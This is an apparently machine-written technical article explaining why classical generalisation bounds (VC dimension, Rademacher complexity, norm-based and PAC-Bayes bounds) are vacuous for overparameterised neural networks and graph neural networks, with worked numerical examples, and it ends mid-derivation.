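# Why VC dimension and Rademacher complexity bounds are vacuous for graph neural networks and overparameterised models

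## Generalisation bounds, graph neural networks and what "vacuous" means

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a machine learning model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s along with the support vector machine, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). The classical bounds become weaker as the set of functions the model could have learned becomes richer. For small models these bounds are often useful. For large neural networks, and for the graph neural networks that make predictions about molecules or social networks, they usually limit the error rate only to a figure such as 180% or several thousand per cent. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous because no model's error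 rate can exceed 100%, so the bound carries no information.

### Training risk, test risk and the gap

The usual setting is classification. An unknown probability distribution produces pairs of an input x (such as an email) and a label y (spam or not spam). A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to every input, and a loss function scores each predicted label. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

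The training risk R̂(f) is the average loss on the m training examples. The test risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. We can't compute R(f) directly because we don't know the distribution. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f). A classifier that errs on 2% of its training examples and 10% of new ones has a gap of 0.08. A small gap does not make a classifier accurate, since one that answers by tossing a coin has almost no gap but is wrong half the time.

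The theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, but it assumes nothing about that distribution's form. The sampling assumption fails in some applications. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery, where chemists select by hand the compounds they test. Graphs raise a similar problem, discussed below.

The hypothesis class F is the set of all functions that a given architecture can compute as its weights vary. Training picks one function from F, usually one with low training risk.

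### Why the guarantee has to cover the whole class

Suppose first that someone fixes a function f before seeing any data. Its training risk is then an average of m independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how far it strays from its mean:

P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

With m = 10,000, the right-hand side falls to 5% at ε ≈ 0.014. So if an engineer writes a spam filter by hand and then tests it on 10,000 emails, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate, at 95% confidence.

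This argument fails after training, because the function then depends on the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case. Inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. The classifier returns the stored label for any input in the training set and +1 for all others. Its training risk is 0 and its test risk is 1/2. This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only to a function fixed before the sample is drawn.

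Selecting the best of many classifiers causes the same problem in a milder form. If 1,000 classifiers each label ten examples by tossing a coin, any one of them has about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is 62%. If the best classifier gets a perfect score, that score is due to luck.

The standard repair is to ask for a guarantee that holds for every function in F at once, so that it holds in particular for whichever one training picks. If F is finite, the union bound delivers this. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any function in F has a training risk more than ε away from its test risk is at most 2|F| exp(−2mε²), where |F| is the number of functions. Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solving for ε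 gives a bound that Zhao proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ sqrt( (ln(2|F|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

The bound is useful because it depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, going from one function to a million widens the margin only from 0.014 to 0.030. Zhao interprets ln|F| as the length of the description needed to identify one member of the class, since a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by chance. The weakness is that the union bound adds the failure probabilities of two nearly identical functions in full, even though they fail on nearly the same samples.

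Uniform convergence is a guarantee that training and test risk are close for every function in a class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that choosing the function with the lowest training risk reaches the best test risk in the class, as the sample grows, if and only if uniform convergence holds. The "only if" applies to the bare rule of minimising training risk. A training algorithm that favours some minimisers over others might do well without uniform convergence on a particular kind of data, and much of the later argument about neural networks concerns that possibility.

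### VC dimension

A neural network has real-valued weights, so its function class F is infinite and any bound that depends on ln|F| is infinite too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted patterns of labels instead of functions. Two-class classifiers can produce at most 2^m patterns on m points, and two functions that produce the same pattern have the same training risk. A class *shatters* a set of points if its functions produce every pattern on that set. The VC dimension D is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

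Straight lines in the plane are the standard example, with points on one side of the line labelled + and points on the other side labelled −. If three points form a triangle, lines can produce all eight possible labellings, so the set is shattered. No set of four points can be shattered. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can give it the opposite label to theirs. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So D = 3. Three points in a row can't be shattered either, because no line labels the outer two + and the middle one −, but the definition only requires that some set of three be shattered.

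Linear classifiers with a bias term in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1, which is also their number of parameters. The two numbers are not equal in general. The class sign(sin(ax)) has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a suitably large a makes the wave oscillate fast enough to produce any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points, however many there are.

A finite D matters because of a counting result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma: once m exceeds D, the class produces at most (em/D)^D patterns on m points, where e ≈ 2.718. With D = 10 and m = 10,000 that is about 10^34 patterns, out of some 10^3010 conceivable ones. The proof of the bound then runs as follows. The test risk depends on how f behaves on every possible input, so one replaces it by the error on an imagined second sample of m examples, the "ghost sample". Two functions that agree on these 2m points are now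 interchangeable, which leaves at most (2em/D)^D cases to distinguish. The union bound over those cases finishes the job. Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides, states the result in its standard form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ sqrt( (8/m) · (D ln(2em/D) + ln(4/δ)) )

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is about 4.4. For D = 10, the term D ln(2em/D) is about 86 and the bound on the gap is 0.27, which is loose but still a guarantee. For D = 1,000, the same term is about 3,996 and the bound is 1.8, which is vacuous because the gap can never exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 near D = 230. Reducing the bound for D = 1,000 to 0.1 would take about 8.6 million examples.

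Mohri also gives a sharper version, sqrt(2D ln(em/D)/m) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), and it changes the numbers a good deal:

| VC dimension D | Standard bound on the gap | Sharper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.79 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 3.68 | 1.43 |

Both columns are for m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Better constants allow a larger D before a bound becomes vacuous, but both bounds are vacuous once D is as large as the number of examples.

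### Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes

The VC dimension takes no account of the data. It is a worst case over every way of placing points, including placements that no real dataset resembles. Rademacher complexity uses the actual training inputs. Toss a fair coin for each input xᵢ and record the result as σᵢ = +1 or −1. Find the function in F whose outputs, also ±1, agree best with these meaningless labels. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average score of that best function over all the coin tosses:

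Rad(F) = E_σ [ max over f in F of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A product σᵢ f(xᵢ) is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. If the best function matches 60% of the random labels on average, the complexity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A class with a single function scores 0. A class that can produce every pattern on the training inputs scores 1. In Mohri's form the bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

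R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Rad(F) + 3 sqrt( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term is 0.04. The gap is therefore at most 0.24 for the class that matches 60% of random labels. For the class that can match all of them, the bound is 1.04, which is vacuous however well the trained model does in practice. Rademacher bounds tend to be much sharper than VC bounds, but evaluating Rad(F) means repeatedly finding the function that best fits random labels, which is usually computationally hard. Theorists therefore bound Rad(F) by something easier to evaluate. One method uses the number of label patterns the class can produce, which is in turn bounded using the VC dimension. This gives the sharper VC bound in the table.

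PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, use a different accounting. Before seeing the data one fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, the prior. After training one chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, for example a small cloud around the trained weights. In its usual textbook form McAllester's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

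E_Q[R(f)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(f)] + sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

Here E_Q is the average over functions drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. The bound does not depend on the number of functions in the class. At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 1,000 adds 0.22 to the bound, and the bound reaches 1 at a divergence of about 20,000. However, the guarantee covers a randomised classifier, and its tightness depends on P, which must be chosen beforehand.

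### When a bound is vacuous

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines a vacuous bound as one whose upper limit on the true error is trivial, such as an error above 100%. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) gives a more general definition, in which the limit is above the largest value the loss can take. A bound that is vacuous in either sense is still true. People who call a bound vacuous may mean any of several faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

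The most obvious fault is that the bound is too large. How large depends on constants. In the table above, the same class and data give a vacuous 1.79 under one theorem and a technically non-vacuous 0.82 under another. Even 0.82 is little reassurance, since tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5 on a two-class problem.

Some bounds also move in the wrong direction, falling when the real generalisation gap rises. This matters because bounds are often used to compare two networks or to predict what happens when a network gets wider. A bound that was always fifty times too large would still work for this, because it would rise and fall with the real gap. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes bounds based on the size of a network's weights as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, in which case networks with better guarantees tend to do worse. *The Physics of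 Data and Tasks* (2025) makes the same criticism, but both papers rely on the same experiments by Jiang and colleagues, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

Bounds that move in the opposite direction to test error are a particular problem for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit the training set exactly. This usually means more parameters than examples, and deep networks typically have orders of magnitude more. A bound that counts parameters gets worse as such a model grows, while the measured test error often improves, sometimes after a peak (double descent).

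The remaining complaint is that a bound may be small, and may even rank models correctly, without explaining anything. If we hold back 10,000 labelled examples, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-back set, Hoeffding's inequality gives the test risk to within 0.014. The inequality applies because the held-back examples played no part in choosing the function. This bound is tight, but it does not explain why the network generalises or what would make it stop. A uniform convergence bound does offer a reason, that the class is too poor to fit noise, but for a large network this may be the wrong reason. As Zhao points out, worst-case counting leaves out the structure of the data, the path the optimiser takes and the solution it reaches. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf had already made the general criticism in 2008 that the worst function in the class determines the bound, while natural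 classifiers do not tend to pick the worst function.

### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each linking a pair of nodes. The nodes might be atoms linked by chemical bonds, people linked by friendships, or papers linked by citations. A computer can store a graph as two matrices. The feature matrix X has one row for each of the n nodes, which lists that node's known properties, such as an atom's element and charge. The adjacency matrix A is an n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge, and a 0 otherwise.

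An ordinary neural network expects inputs of a fixed size and in a fixed order, but graphs vary in size and the numbering of their nodes is arbitrary. Message passing handles both problems. As *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) describes it, every node starts with its own features as its representation. In each layer, every node combines its neighbours' representations with an operation that ignores order, such as a sum or an average, and uses the result to update its own. After t layers, a node's representation depends only on the part of the graph within t steps of it.

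The graph convolutional network, or GCN, is the simplest widely used version, and most of the theory concerns it. One layer is a single line of matrix algebra:

H ← σ(S H W)

H holds the current node representations, one row per node, and begins as X. The diffusion matrix S, computed from A and then left fixed, mixes each row with its neighbours' rows. W is a matrix of trainable weights that recombines the columns, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the common "row-normalised" choice of S, each node's row is replaced by the average of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The other common choice gives two linked nodes i and j the mixing weight 1/sqrt((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, which limits the influence of nodes with many links.

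A chain of three nodes, a–b–c, with single features 3, 0 and 6, shows the effect of S. Without W and σ, one round of averaging gives 1.5, 3 and 3, because a averages 3 and 0, b averages all three numbers, and c averages 0 and 6. A second round gives 2.25, 2.5 and 3. The spread falls from 6 to 1.5 to 0.75, and with more rounds the nodes become indistinguishable. This is oversmoothing, one reason many GNNs get much worse as they get deeper. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) lists it among the behaviours that classical bounds cannot account for, because those bounds are not adapted to the training process.

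The number of weights in W depends on the number of features, not on the size of the graph, so the same trained GCN can run on a graph of ten nodes or ten million. When the prediction is about a whole graph, a step called the readout combines all the node representations into one vector, again using an operation that ignores node order, such as a sum, mean or maximum. An ordinary classifier then makes the prediction from that vector.

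### Classifying graphs and labelling nodes

In graph classification, the training set consists of m separate graphs, each with its own label, such as m molecules labelled toxic or non-toxic. The classical theory applies almost unchanged, with a graph in place of an input x. The m graphs are drawn independently from a distribution, the hypothesis class is the set of functions that the GNN can compute, and the VC and Rademacher bounds hold as stated above. To apply them, we need to work out how large D or Rad(F) is for a given GNN.

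In node classification, there is one graph with labels for only m of its n nodes, and the task is to predict the rest. An example is predicting the political affiliation of every member of a social network from the few who declare one. Learning theorists call this setting transductive because the unlabelled nodes, with their features and links, are available during training. Models for this task are easily overparameterised. If each node has 1,000 features and the first layer of a GCN turns them into 16 numbers, that layer alone has 16,000 weights, and there may be only a couple of hundred labelled nodes to train them.

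*Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) describes several incompatible definitions of the generalisation gap for node-level prediction. Some researchers treat each example as a fresh graph drawn together with one of its nodes. Others fix the graph and treat its nodes as independent draws, an assumption that Vasileiou and colleagues call neither widely accepted nor particularly intuitive. It is hard to defend because a node's prediction depends on its neighbours' features, so two nearby nodes share much of their input. The transductive definition drops the distribution over inputs. The graph is given, the randomness lies in which m nodes have labels, and the test risk is an average over nodes of this one graph. Bounds for this setting need their own measure of complexity, a transductive Rademacher complexity that allows for the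 unlabelled nodes.

### Homophily and the contextual stochastic block model

Whether averaging over neighbours helps depends on whether linked nodes tend to share a label. In a homophilic graph they do, as friends often share political views. The neighbours' features are then extra noisy readings of a node's own class, and averaging cancels some of the noise. In a heterophilic graph, such as a trade network linking buyers to sellers, linked nodes tend to have different labels, so averaging blends the classes together.

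Theorists study this with a random graph called the contextual stochastic block model, or CSBM. Each node has an equal chance of belonging to either of two communities, and its community is the label to be predicted. Its features are drawn at random from a distribution centred at μ for one community and at −μ for the other. Each pair of nodes then gets an edge with probability p if the two belong to the same community and q otherwise. The case p > q is called homophily, and p < q is called heterophily. If μ is small, the two feature distributions overlap, and the features alone are not enough to determine a node's community.

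With 1,000 nodes, p = 0.02 and q = 0.005, a typical node has ten neighbours from its own community and two or three from the other. The average of its neighbours' features is centred at 0.6 times its own community's centre, but the noise in an average over about twelve nodes is some 3.5 times smaller than in one node's features. The community therefore stands out from the noise about twice as clearly in the average as in a single node's features. If p = q, the average contains no information about the community. If the values of p and q are swapped, the average points just as strongly towards the wrong community. A trained weight could reverse the sign, but a GCN also mixes in the node's own features, which now offset the neighbours'.

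Because the whole distribution of a CSBM is known, a theorist can calculate the test risk of a simple enough GCN on it instead of bounding it. According to Ayday and colleagues, such calculations for networks with trained weights have so far covered only GCNs without the nonlinearity σ.

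## Why parameter counts and weight norms give vacuous bounds for large networks

### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

Deep networks usually have a larger VC dimension than linear classifiers with the same number of parameters, because depth increases it. Most of the theory concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with W weights (a count here, not the matrix W of a GCN layer) in L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W·L·log W. For nearly every combination of W and L, the paper also constructs networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times W·L·log(W/L). The two expressions agree up to a constant unless the network has almost as many layers as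 weights, so the upper bound can be tightened very little.

The upper bound comes from counting the labellings a network can give to m fixed inputs as its weights vary. For each input, every ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, and these on/off states divide the weight space into regions. Within one region, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the weights, of degree at most L. A limited number of low-degree polynomials can produce only a limited number of sign patterns, and therefore of labellings. The bound grows with depth because a weight near the input affects every later layer, so the proof counts it again at each one.

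The lower bound uses bit extraction. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 100 columns, with an arbitrary 0 or 1 in every cell, and the network must return the entry for any row and column. It can store each row as a single weight whose 100 binary digits are the row's entries. The first layer selects the weight for the right row, and later layers strip off its digits one by one until they reach the right column. The simplest version of the construction needs 4,202 weights and 503 layers, and it shatters all 100,000 cells. Ordinary training would not produce such a network, since a standard 32-bit number holds only 24 significant binary digits. The VC dimension still counts it because it covers every setting of the weights.

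Suppose a modest image classifier has one hidden layer of 512 units and about 1.2 million weights. It sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, into two groups such as animals and vehicles. With L = 2, W·L·ln W is about 34 million. Mohri's sharper bound on the generalisation gap falls below 1 at m = 50,000 only if D is below about 9,200. Once D exceeds m, the class may produce all 2^m label patterns, and the bound stays at sqrt(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 however large D becomes. If D is 34 million, the bound falls to 1 only with about 180 million images, and to 0.1 only with about 57 billion.

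The constant in front of W·L·log W is uncertain, but it hardly matters. As Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters. Even D = 1.2 million would require some 6.5 million images before the bound reached 1. Dziugaite and Roy trained several networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a first layer of only 72 units already has 56,448 weights, more than there are training images. The networks they used were much larger:

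| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper bound on the VC dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 1.8% |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 1.5% |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 66 million | 1.6% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 1.3% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 1.5% |

The VC figures rise sevenfold while the test error stays roughly flat, so they do not track the trend in test error or its size. Depth is not the main cause, because Zhao's bound for networks whose units output only a sign is of order W log W, with no factor for depth, and it too becomes useful only when there are about as many examples as parameters.

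### Training on random labels

These figures describe what a network could compute with the right weights, but training might only reach a small, simple part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard architectures twice each on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with one of the ten labels chosen at random for every image, and kept the architecture, optimiser and settings the same. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network that can only express simple rules should fail to fit them.

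The networks fitted them almost perfectly. The table gives the results without explicit regularisation (the usual methods for discouraging overfitting). Every network also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
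| Same, without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network during training. With ten classes, guessing would get 10% right. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not retuned any settings.

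They also corrupted a gradually increasing share of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level, and the test error rose steadily towards 90%, so a network can pick up the remaining signal while memorising the wrong labels. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks fitted those too, and started to converge sooner than with random labels on real photographs. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, AlexNet did not converge on random labels, but Inception and the plain networks still fitted them.

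Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + d parameters can produce any labelling of m distinct points in d dimensions. The network uses d weights to project the points onto a line, where they all land at different positions. It uses m thresholds to place one ReLU unit just before each projected point. The remaining m parameters are the units' output weights, which can be set one at a time from left to right. Each unit leaves the output at earlier points unchanged, so its weight can be chosen to give its own point any desired value. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 103,072 parameters are enough, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

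### Why the Rademacher bound becomes trivial

The random-label experiment comes close to measuring the empirical Rademacher complexity directly. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but Dziugaite and Roy ran a two-class version. They gave the 55,000 MNIST images random ±1 labels and trained the network with 600 hidden units for 120 passes through the data instead of 20. The network reached a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%.

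The trained network matches 99.3% of the random labels and misses 0.7%, so it scores 0.993 − 0.007 = 0.986, and the best function in the class must score at least as much. Rademacher complexity is the average of this best score over all possible sets of random labels. The experiment used only one set, but changing one label changes the best score by at most 2/m, so McDiarmid's inequality gives 95% confidence that the average is no more than about 0.01 below the observed score. The Rademacher complexity of this class on these images is therefore at least 0.97, and it can't exceed 1.

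Mohri's Rademacher bound adds this complexity and a sampling term, which is 0.02 at m = 55,000 and δ = 0.05, to the training error. The bound on the test error is therefore at least 0.99 even if the training error is zero. The same architecture trained on the true digits has a test error of 1.8%, but it has the same complexity term as the network that learned nothing, because Rad(F) depends on the images and the class but not on the true labels.

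Restricting F to the functions that training can reach does not help much. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if that smaller class were simple, the random labels would have produced a high training error. They did not, even though the optimiser was the same one used for the true labels. To avoid this problem, the class must depend on something that differs between the two trained networks, such as the size of their weights.

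### Measuring the size of the weights

Peter Bartlett argued in the 1990s that how well a network generalises depends more on the size of its weights than on their number. A network with a million tiny weights can produce only slowly varying functions, which can't give two nearby inputs different labels with much confidence.

Confidence here means the margin, which is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the other outputs. The classifier picks the class with the largest output, so a positive margin means it labels the example correctly. The size of a margin means little on its own, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses. Doubling every weight in a five-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies all outputs, and so all margins, by 32 without changing any prediction, so a valid bound has to divide out this scale.

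For that purpose, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the spectral norm ‖A‖ of a weight matrix A, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the network's output can change. For weight matrices A₁, …, A_L they define the spectral complexity

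C(f) = ‖A₁‖ · ‖A₂‖ · … · ‖A_L‖ × ( Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

where ‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ. The second factor measures how widely each layer spreads its weight over many units. If the inputs have a typical length B, their theorem gives, with high probability and for every margin γ > 0 and every setting of the weights at once,

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + Õ( B · C(f) / (γ √m) )

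R̂_γ(f) is the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most γ, and Õ hides constants, logarithms and a small term for the failure probability. The number of weights does not appear outside the logarithms. In the doubling example, C(f) and γ both grow by a factor of 32, so the bound stays the same.

The product of norms comes from the proof, which replaces the infinite class with a finite list of networks. Each weight matrix is replaced with the nearest entry on a finite list of matrices, which causes a small error in that layer's output. Each later layer can multiply this error by up to its spectral norm. To keep the final error below γ, the list for an early layer must be finer by the product of all the later norms. The logarithm of the list's length grows with the square of the required precision, and the Rademacher complexity grows with the square root of that logarithm, so the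 product enters the bound to the first power. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 contribute a factor of 1,024, which takes about a million times more examples to offset.

The proof assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as it can. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) measured how errors spread through a trained VGG-19, a deep convolutional network. They added random noise to the input of one layer, a tenth the length of the signal, and tracked it through the later layers. The noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal, because the layers amplify directions that carry information about real images and random errors mostly miss those directions.

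However, a better proof for the same class could not remove the product of norms from the bound. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that the class of all ReLU networks whose product of norms is at most r has a Rademacher complexity at least proportional to r. This class includes networks whose layers do all stretch in the same direction. A tighter bound must use some further property of trained networks, such as their tolerance of compression, which Arora and colleagues showed.

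### What norm bounds come to on real networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested whether their complexity measure follows the difficulty of the task by training AlexNet with stochastic gradient descent and no regularisation. The product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, on both true and random labels. It kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing by the margin removed this growth. After normalisation, margins were clearly larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and smaller with random labels than with true ones. Margins on CIFAR-100 were similar to those on CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100. A VC bound can't distinguish between these labellings.

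Arora and colleagues computed several norm bounds for a VGG-19 with 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best of the older ones, a version of the spectral bound, came to about 10^15, far above the VC dimension. This figure is used like a parameter count and divided by the number of examples. With 50,000 examples the quotient is 2 × 10^10, and its square root limits the generalisation gap to about 140,000, where a limit of 1 would already be vacuous. They left out depth and logarithmic factors, which makes the comparison with the VC dimension somewhat unfair, but those factors are too small to close the difference, so the norm bound gave a worse guarantee on this network than counting the weights.

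Dziugaite and Roy found the same problem in a far smaller network, with one hidden layer of 600 units, on two-class MNIST. They used a bound based on the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output and sums the products. For this network the bound reaches 1 when the path norm is about 11 times the margin. The usual random initialisation gives a path norm of roughly 400, so the bound is vacuous before training starts. They therefore began with weights 400 times smaller. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance, because the path norm grew faster than the margins. Penalising the path norm heavily enough to keep the bound below 1 left the training error at 20% to 30%, and the bound was still no better than guessing.

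Later measurements have not changed this much. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe such bounds as typically vacuous but defend the quantities inside them, which tend to rise with the difficulty of the task. However, when they limited the norms of a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, during training, it kept about the same error with much smaller norms, and the norms it needed were similar for easy and hard datasets. The higher norms on hard tasks may therefore result from unconstrained training rather than from what the task requires. These quantities do even worse in comparisons between different networks, given the negative correlations that *Bound to Disagree* mentions. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) reports that some norm bounds even grow with the size of the training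 set. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes most norm-based bounds as vacuous, and *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still treats products of spectral norms and the VC dimension as the results to improve on.

### Vacuous bounds are true, and nearly optimal in the worst case

A vacuous VC bound is still true, and it is close to the best possible bound on the error when nothing is known about the distribution of the data.

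A class with VC dimension D shatters some set of D points. Suppose each input is drawn uniformly from these points, and each point's label is fixed beforehand by a coin toss. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a function that gets every label right. A learning algorithm that receives m examples learns the labels of at most m points and can only guess the rest, so it gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected test error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least ½(1 − m/D), so some labelling gives at least that error. With D = 1.2 million and m = 50,000, this comes to 0.48. The argument applies to every possible learning algorithm. More refined versions show that, when the class contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed in the worst case matches the VC prediction up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

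In Dziugaite and Roy's run on randomly labelled images, the generalisation gap was 0.50. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the images and the sample size has the same value for random and true labels, so it must be at least 0.50 for both.

There is still a reasonable case for blaming the theory. Textbooks used it to explain success and give advice, saying that a model generalises because its class is simple or because training gives up some fit for simplicity. Large networks generalise without either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off random cropping of the images and weight decay, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Dziugaite and Roy add that even if training finds solutions with small norms, this does not explain low test error unless the bound for those norms is below 1. Many theorists had assumed that the bound was good enough "qualitatively".

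Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the theorems are correct but these networks do not meet their conditions. A finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every distribution. The theory does not imply that a learner without such a guarantee must fail, though many statisticians read it that way. A very rich class may do well on a restricted family of distributions that suits it, and correctly labelled natural photographs may be such a family. This defence of the theorems seems right, but it does not support the textbook explanation that the networks succeed because the class is small, and it does not explain what the suitable distributions have in common.

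Knowing the distribution would not remove every difficulty either. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider data with noisy labels, where even the best possible classifier has an error rate of q. A network that fits its training set perfectly still has a test error of at least q, so its generalisation gap is at least q however large the training set is. They conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous for such models, which is too strong for small q, since with q = 0.05 a bound of 0.1 would still be informative. But uniform convergence requires the gap to shrink to zero as the training set grows, which is impossible here.

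## Whether any uniform convergence bound can explain trained networks

Limiting the size of the weights does not make the bounds informative, and stricter limits on the class may also fail for some overparameterised models. The smallest class that a uniform convergence bound could cover contains only the functions that training produces on typical datasets. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that for these models even this class is too large to give an informative bound.

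### Norms that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using stochastic gradient descent on one image at a time. They stopped when a network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10, which makes networks trained on different numbers of images comparable. As the number of training images m increased, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.43. The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to m.

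Norm bounds have √m in the denominator, but here the numerator grew faster than √m. The spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a closely related bound both rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, using sixteen times as many training images cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 but raises the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. Bounds based on parameter counts, by contrast, shrink as the training set grows.

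The bounds improved with larger batches, so the effect depends on the training settings. The distance from initialisation also grew with a squared loss, so the cross-entropy loss, which can push weights towards infinity, is not the only cause. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained two networks from the same initial weights on separate datasets, and the distance between the two networks' final weights grew with m in much the same way. Measuring distance from a better reference point would therefore not help. The weights seem to contain a lot of information specific to the training examples.

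### A linear classifier with flipped noise

Their main example reproduces this in a linear model. Each input has a few signal coordinates x₁ and N noise coordinates x₂, with N much larger than m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so x₁ determines the label. The noise coordinates are Gaussian with variance 32/N, independent of each other and of y, so x₂ has a squared length of about 32.

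The classifier predicts the sign of h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and a gradient step with learning rate 1 adds y·x for every training example. The result is

w₁ = 2mu,  w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ x₂⁽ⁱ⁾

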